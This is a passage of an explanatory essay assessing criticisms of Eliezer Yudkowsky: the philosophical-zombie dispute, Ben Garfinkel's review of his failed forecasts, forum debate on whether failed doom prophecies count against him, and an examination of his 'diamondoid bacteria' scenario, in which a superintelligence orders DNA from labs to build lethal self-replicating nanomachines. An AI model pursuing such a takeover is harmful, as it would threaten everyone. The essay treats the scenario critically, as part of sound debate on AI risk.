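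In August 2023 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who used to read Yudkowsky religiously, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky was frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. The blogger found him persuasive on unfamiliar subjects, such as quantum physics, but unreasonable on nearly every subject the blogger knew about. The post's examples were about consciousness, decision theory and animal minds. It also complained that Yudkowsky often makes vague predictions without probabilities and later suggests that he was mostly right.

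The one about consciousness concerns philosophical zombies, beings identical to people, atom for atom, but with no inner experience. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something over and above the physical. Yudkowsky objected that consciousness would then be a by-product with no effects, and it would be an astonishing coincidence that people talk about it accurately. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that you can accept the argument and still think consciousness has effects. Yudkowsky had therefore attacked one version of the view as if it were the whole view.

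Yudkowsky replied to the blogger that a zombie does and says everything a person does, for purely physical reasons. Whatever the zombie lacks therefore can't be what makes people talk about consciousness, he argued, and philosophers who think otherwise have confused themselves. That is a serious argument that these philosophers *ought* to accept that consciousness is a by-product with no physical effects. His original essay had gone further and treated the name for that view as the standard name for their position. He refused to answer the rest of the post because it opened with personal attacks, and he wondered whether fake accounts had voted it up. The blogger later softened the post, calling its original tone unnecessarily hostile.

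A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness gave the fairest reply. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was wrong about zombies, but said the mistake was subtle and that many philosophers think the argument, given some further assumptions, implies that consciousness is an idle by-product. A professional philosopher who reviewed a decision theory paper by Yudkowsky and Soares thought a journal might publish it after revisions, which is an achievement for people with no formal training. The commenter still called Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence about AI doom "genuinely crazy". Someone else pointed out that three examples from a long career can't show that a person is *frequently* wrong.

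The blogger later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, disagreed with much of the review but called the blogger smart and clearly in good faith, whereas members of a cult don't usually speak so well of people who have left.

### His record on technology

Mistakes about zombies are weak evidence of mistakes about AI. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, looked at how Yudkowsky's earlier claims about dangerous technology had turned out, which is more relevant. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel also takes the risk seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and called that extremely high.

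He gave six examples:

1. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default.
2. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that could rewrite itself and soon take over the world. They would need little computing power. Actual progress has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.
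4. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, although his arguments leaned heavily on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and still had large gaps.
5. He relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Critics say the theorem tells us little about how real AI systems will behave.
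6. He has never publicly taken this record into account. He has written about his early errors, but mainly about his failure to see that alignment was hard.

Only the first two are plain misses, while the other four depend more on your view of disputes that were still going on. Yudkowsky made both misses when he was very young. Garfinkel answered that old forecasts are the easiest to judge, because it takes years to find out how a prediction or argument holds up.

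Garfinkel said from the start that he had cherry-picked the examples, and gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something, which he later did. In reflections added after the discussion, he conceded that he hadn't really defended his main claim, since he never weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He said he had used the first examples that came to mind, and might drop the one about coherence arguments. He stood by the nanotechnology example, which is much like Yudkowsky's present forecast. Lots of people write something silly at 20, but very few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it.

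The strongest objection came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people have cleaner records because they never said anything bold enough to be badly wrong. Ngo would follow Yudkowsky on which dangers to take seriously but discount his certainty. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and judging probabilities well are different talents. Overconfidence may even have helped a pioneer reach an idea first. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

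Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, showed why the exact probability can matter. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that is right, AI will kill everyone in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 anyway, so preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no threat. A charity that simply adopted Yudkowsky's number would stop trying to prevent pandemics. If the chance of doom is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

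Ngo didn't want anyone to adopt the number. He suggested assuming that Yudkowsky is about twice as confident as he should be, and then giving the corrected view perhaps 30% of the weight you give to experts. He said his own credence in Yudkowsky's general picture of AI was 15 or 20%.

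## How did listeners and people close to the rationalist community respond?

Garfinkel and the people who answered him argued about Yudkowsky's record in general, a year before the episode came out. There are few reactions to the episode itself. The main one is a three-comment exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is far too little to show what effective altruists or rationalists as a whole thought of it.

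Yudkowsky is not known to have replied. Anyone the hosts cover can come on the show and argue with them, but Kavanagh told Clearer Thinking in 2026 that very few people had done so in hundreds of episodes. The main ones he could think of were Sam Harris, the streamer Destiny, Jimmy Dore, Robert Wright and Chris Williamson. Yudkowsky's absence from that list doesn't mean much, because Kavanagh said most subjects try to ignore critical coverage and avoid drawing attention to it. Listeners may have discussed the episode on the show's subreddit, although Kavanagh said most of its 70,000 or 80,000 members don't know there's a podcast.

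### Three comments on a forum

On 5 July 2023, less than four weeks after the episode came out, Joseph Lemien wrote about it in a thread of short posts he had started the year before (Lemien, *Joseph's Quick takes*, 2022). He had heard two or three earlier episodes and thought the hosts rambled and joked too much, but found their interpretations "harsh but fair". He was still partway through this one when he wrote, and thought their critiques, including the red flags, were reasonable but "not rock-solid".

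Lemien has the same difficulty with any claim that the world is about to end, which is that many people have made such claims and been wrong. Those failures don't show that this claim is wrong, but he thought they were perhaps a reason to question it before accepting it.

Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who said he was ignorant of the topic, replied the same evening. He agreed with Lemien's logic, but thought the endless run of failed predictions of apocalypse was "some pretty strong induction" and justified both asking for extraordinary evidence and refusing to take the claim at face value.

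The third commenter was titotal, a computational physicist who has written several critiques of Yudkowsky. titotal pointed out that people have limited time to investigate apocalypses, so if they look closely at one of the main advocates and find dubious reasoning and poor science, dismissing the whole idea is "a fairly understandable response". The example of poor science was Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI mixes proteins to make "diamondoid bacteria". If people in AI safety don't want the idea dismissed, titotal wrote, they should find better arguments and better spokespeople, and be more willing to criticise bad reasoning on their own side.

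Lemien's comment has a score of 10 on the forum, and the two replies have 7 and 5. His offer in the same thread to look over strangers' CVs has 60.

### Do failed prophecies count against this one?

All three commenters accepted that old failures don't prove Yudkowsky wrong. It is harder to say how much those failures should lower anyone's confidence in him, but simple arithmetic helps.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand predictions of the end of the world is true. The odds that a given prediction is true then start at 1 to 999. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false raises the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely raises them to 100 to 999, or about 9%. Roughly even odds would require evidence that is a thousand times as likely.

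So Del Río Rodríguez has a good point. Anyone who starts at one in a thousand needs very strong evidence before concluding, as Yudkowsky does, that doom is probable. The pieces of evidence also have to be independent. If the same argument convinced two famous scientists to worry about AI, you can't multiply the odds once for each scientist.

But 9% is an enormous chance of everyone dying. Even 1% is far more than most people would accept from a new power station. Someone could agree with the argument from failed prophecies, conclude that Yudkowsky is wildly overconfident, and still want governments to spend a lot of money on the problem.

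The answer also depends on the starting figure, and nobody knows what it should be. One in a thousand is generous if AI doom is grouped with dates for Judgement Day worked out from scripture, but it may be too low if AI doom is grouped with scientists' warnings about dangerous technologies, some of which were about real dangers. Yudkowsky can't exclude the failed predictions, though, because one of them is his own early nanotechnology forecast, which Garfinkel criticised in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

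Another problem with counting failed predictions of human extinction is that nobody would be around to count a correct one. Survivors will always find that every past prediction failed, whether such predictions are nearly always wrong or right one time in ten, so the record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The record can't show that correct predictions of doom are rare, because the cases missing from it are all correct predictions. But it does show that people often become convinced the end is near when it isn't, so a sincere, intelligent person's conviction is weak evidence by itself. Disasters that leave survivors don't have this gap in the record. If people who predict catastrophe were good at spotting danger, they should have a decent record on wars, famines and epidemics, which we can check.

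titotal's argument is about time, so it doesn't depend on any of these numbers. A person with one free evening who finds bad chemistry in a well-known advocate's case can reasonably go and do something else. That's a much worse excuse for a government, or for anyone whose job is to assess the danger. They have time to read a second advocate, and by July 2023 they could have chosen Hinton or Bengio.

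### Diamondoid bacteria

titotal's example comes from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", the essay that Fridman's page links to. The hosts don't mention it in their description of the episode, so titotal may have been thinking of Yudkowsky's wider case.

In the scenario, a superintelligence learns to predict how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It mixes the proteins they send back to form a crude molecular workshop. The workshop builds better tools, which build tiny machines out of diamondoid, a very stiff material whose carbon atoms are arranged much as in diamond. As quoted in *Grey goo is unlikely*, these "bacteria" copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, perhaps ride the jetstream around the world, get into people's blood and "strike on a timer".

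In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, published nearly three months after the forum exchange, titotal (2023) looked into whether anyone could build such things. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own. titotal found no use of it online before Yudkowsky tweeted it in September 2021, and none in the scientific literature. titotal warned that readers who looked it up would think Yudkowsky had invented it.

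Scientists had worked on something similar, however. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular-scale factories that would assemble objects a few atoms at a time. In the early 2000s, a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one from diamond-like materials and hoped to have commercial versions by 2030.

One early task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. A tool that small has to hold the atoms with a chemical bond and then break the bond to release them, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping it away. In one set of simulations, the better of two designs failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation, but titotal found this hard to believe.

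The only experimental team to join the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging the diamond surface was so difficult that only one group had ever done it, and without an image nobody could tell whether the atoms had landed. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, molecular factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

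titotal argued that a superintelligence, though presumably faster than the 2023 rate, couldn't do all the work by calculation, because the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this complicated. It would need experiments, and somebody would have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time, which would slow down even a very clever machine. But titotal restricted most of this analysis to the next decade or so and assumed that AI wouldn't rapidly make itself smarter. One reader of the LessWrong copy, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, objected that the article was mainly about what human researchers could manage soon, while Yudkowsky is worried about something much more capable. The objection is fair, because the failed project is good evidence that the problem is hard for people but weaker evidence that it would be hard for a superintelligence.

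Yudkowsky defended himself in reply to a later article by titotal, who attacked his claim that biology doesn't use covalent bonds (strong bonds in which atoms share electrons). titotal called this one of the "dumbest and most obviously false claims" Yudkowsky had ever made. But Yudkowsky agreed that his line about biology sticking to "ionic bonds and static cling" was badly put, because it ignored lignin, the tough material in wood, and he said he would stop using it.

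Yudkowsky kept his main point that physics allows molecular machines much stronger than anything alive. He argued that evolution never found them because it works through small mutations, and such designs are very hard to reach that way. He says this sets a "lower bound" on how a superintelligence could kill us. He thinks it could do at least as well as diamondoid bacteria that kill everyone on Earth in the same second, and it might think of something better, so he isn't predicting that particular method.

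This is a sensible way to argue about an opponent smarter than you, but a scenario has to be possible to set a lower bound. If nobody, however clever, can build diamondoid bacteria, this scenario doesn't set one.

An organic chemist gave some reasons to doubt it when titotal shared the second article on a forum hostile to Yudkowsky:

- Everything breaks. A living cell constantly takes its damaged proteins apart and reuses the pieces, which is fairly cheap because the links between the pieces come apart easily. A damaged diamondoid machine might need dismantling atom by atom.
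- Weak bonds can add up to a strong material. Kevlar gets much of its strength from large numbers of weak bonds between neighbouring strands, so swapping weak bonds for strong ones doesn't automatically make a better machine.
- The proposed methods of assembly seem to need a high vacuum and extreme cold, but the bacteria would have to copy themselves in air or water.

The chemist plainly despised Yudkowsky and called one of his replies cultish, but the chemical arguments don't depend on that. The third point is a particular problem for a machine that is supposed to reproduce in the open air, though the arguments don't prove that every design would fail.

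### Does the case for doom need them?

The case for doom needs a superintelligence to have *some* way of defeating humanity, and diamondoid bacteria are only one candidate. titotal agreed, saying the article investigated one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. Another commenter said highly engineered ordinary bacteria could do the killing.

Still, losing the example weakens Yudkowsky's case somewhat. One reader imagined a woman named Alice who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows her that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. Alice could still be right, but people should trust her prediction a bit less than before.

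Someone replied that the analogy was wrong because Yudkowsky's theory is more like a warning that there's a saboteur on board, and the boilers were only his answer when people asked what a saboteur could do. The first reader's side had a good response. If people offered the ten clearest ways a saboteur could sink the ship and none of them would work, you would surely worry less about the saboteur, so you should worry slightly less when the first one fails.

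How much less depends on the example's role in the argument. Diamondoid bacteria would let an AI kill everyone at once, without warning, and then carry on without human factories or power stations. An engineered plague might kill nearly everyone, but an AI that still needed people to keep the electricity on would have to wait until it had its own robots and power supplies, which would give people longer to notice what it was doing.
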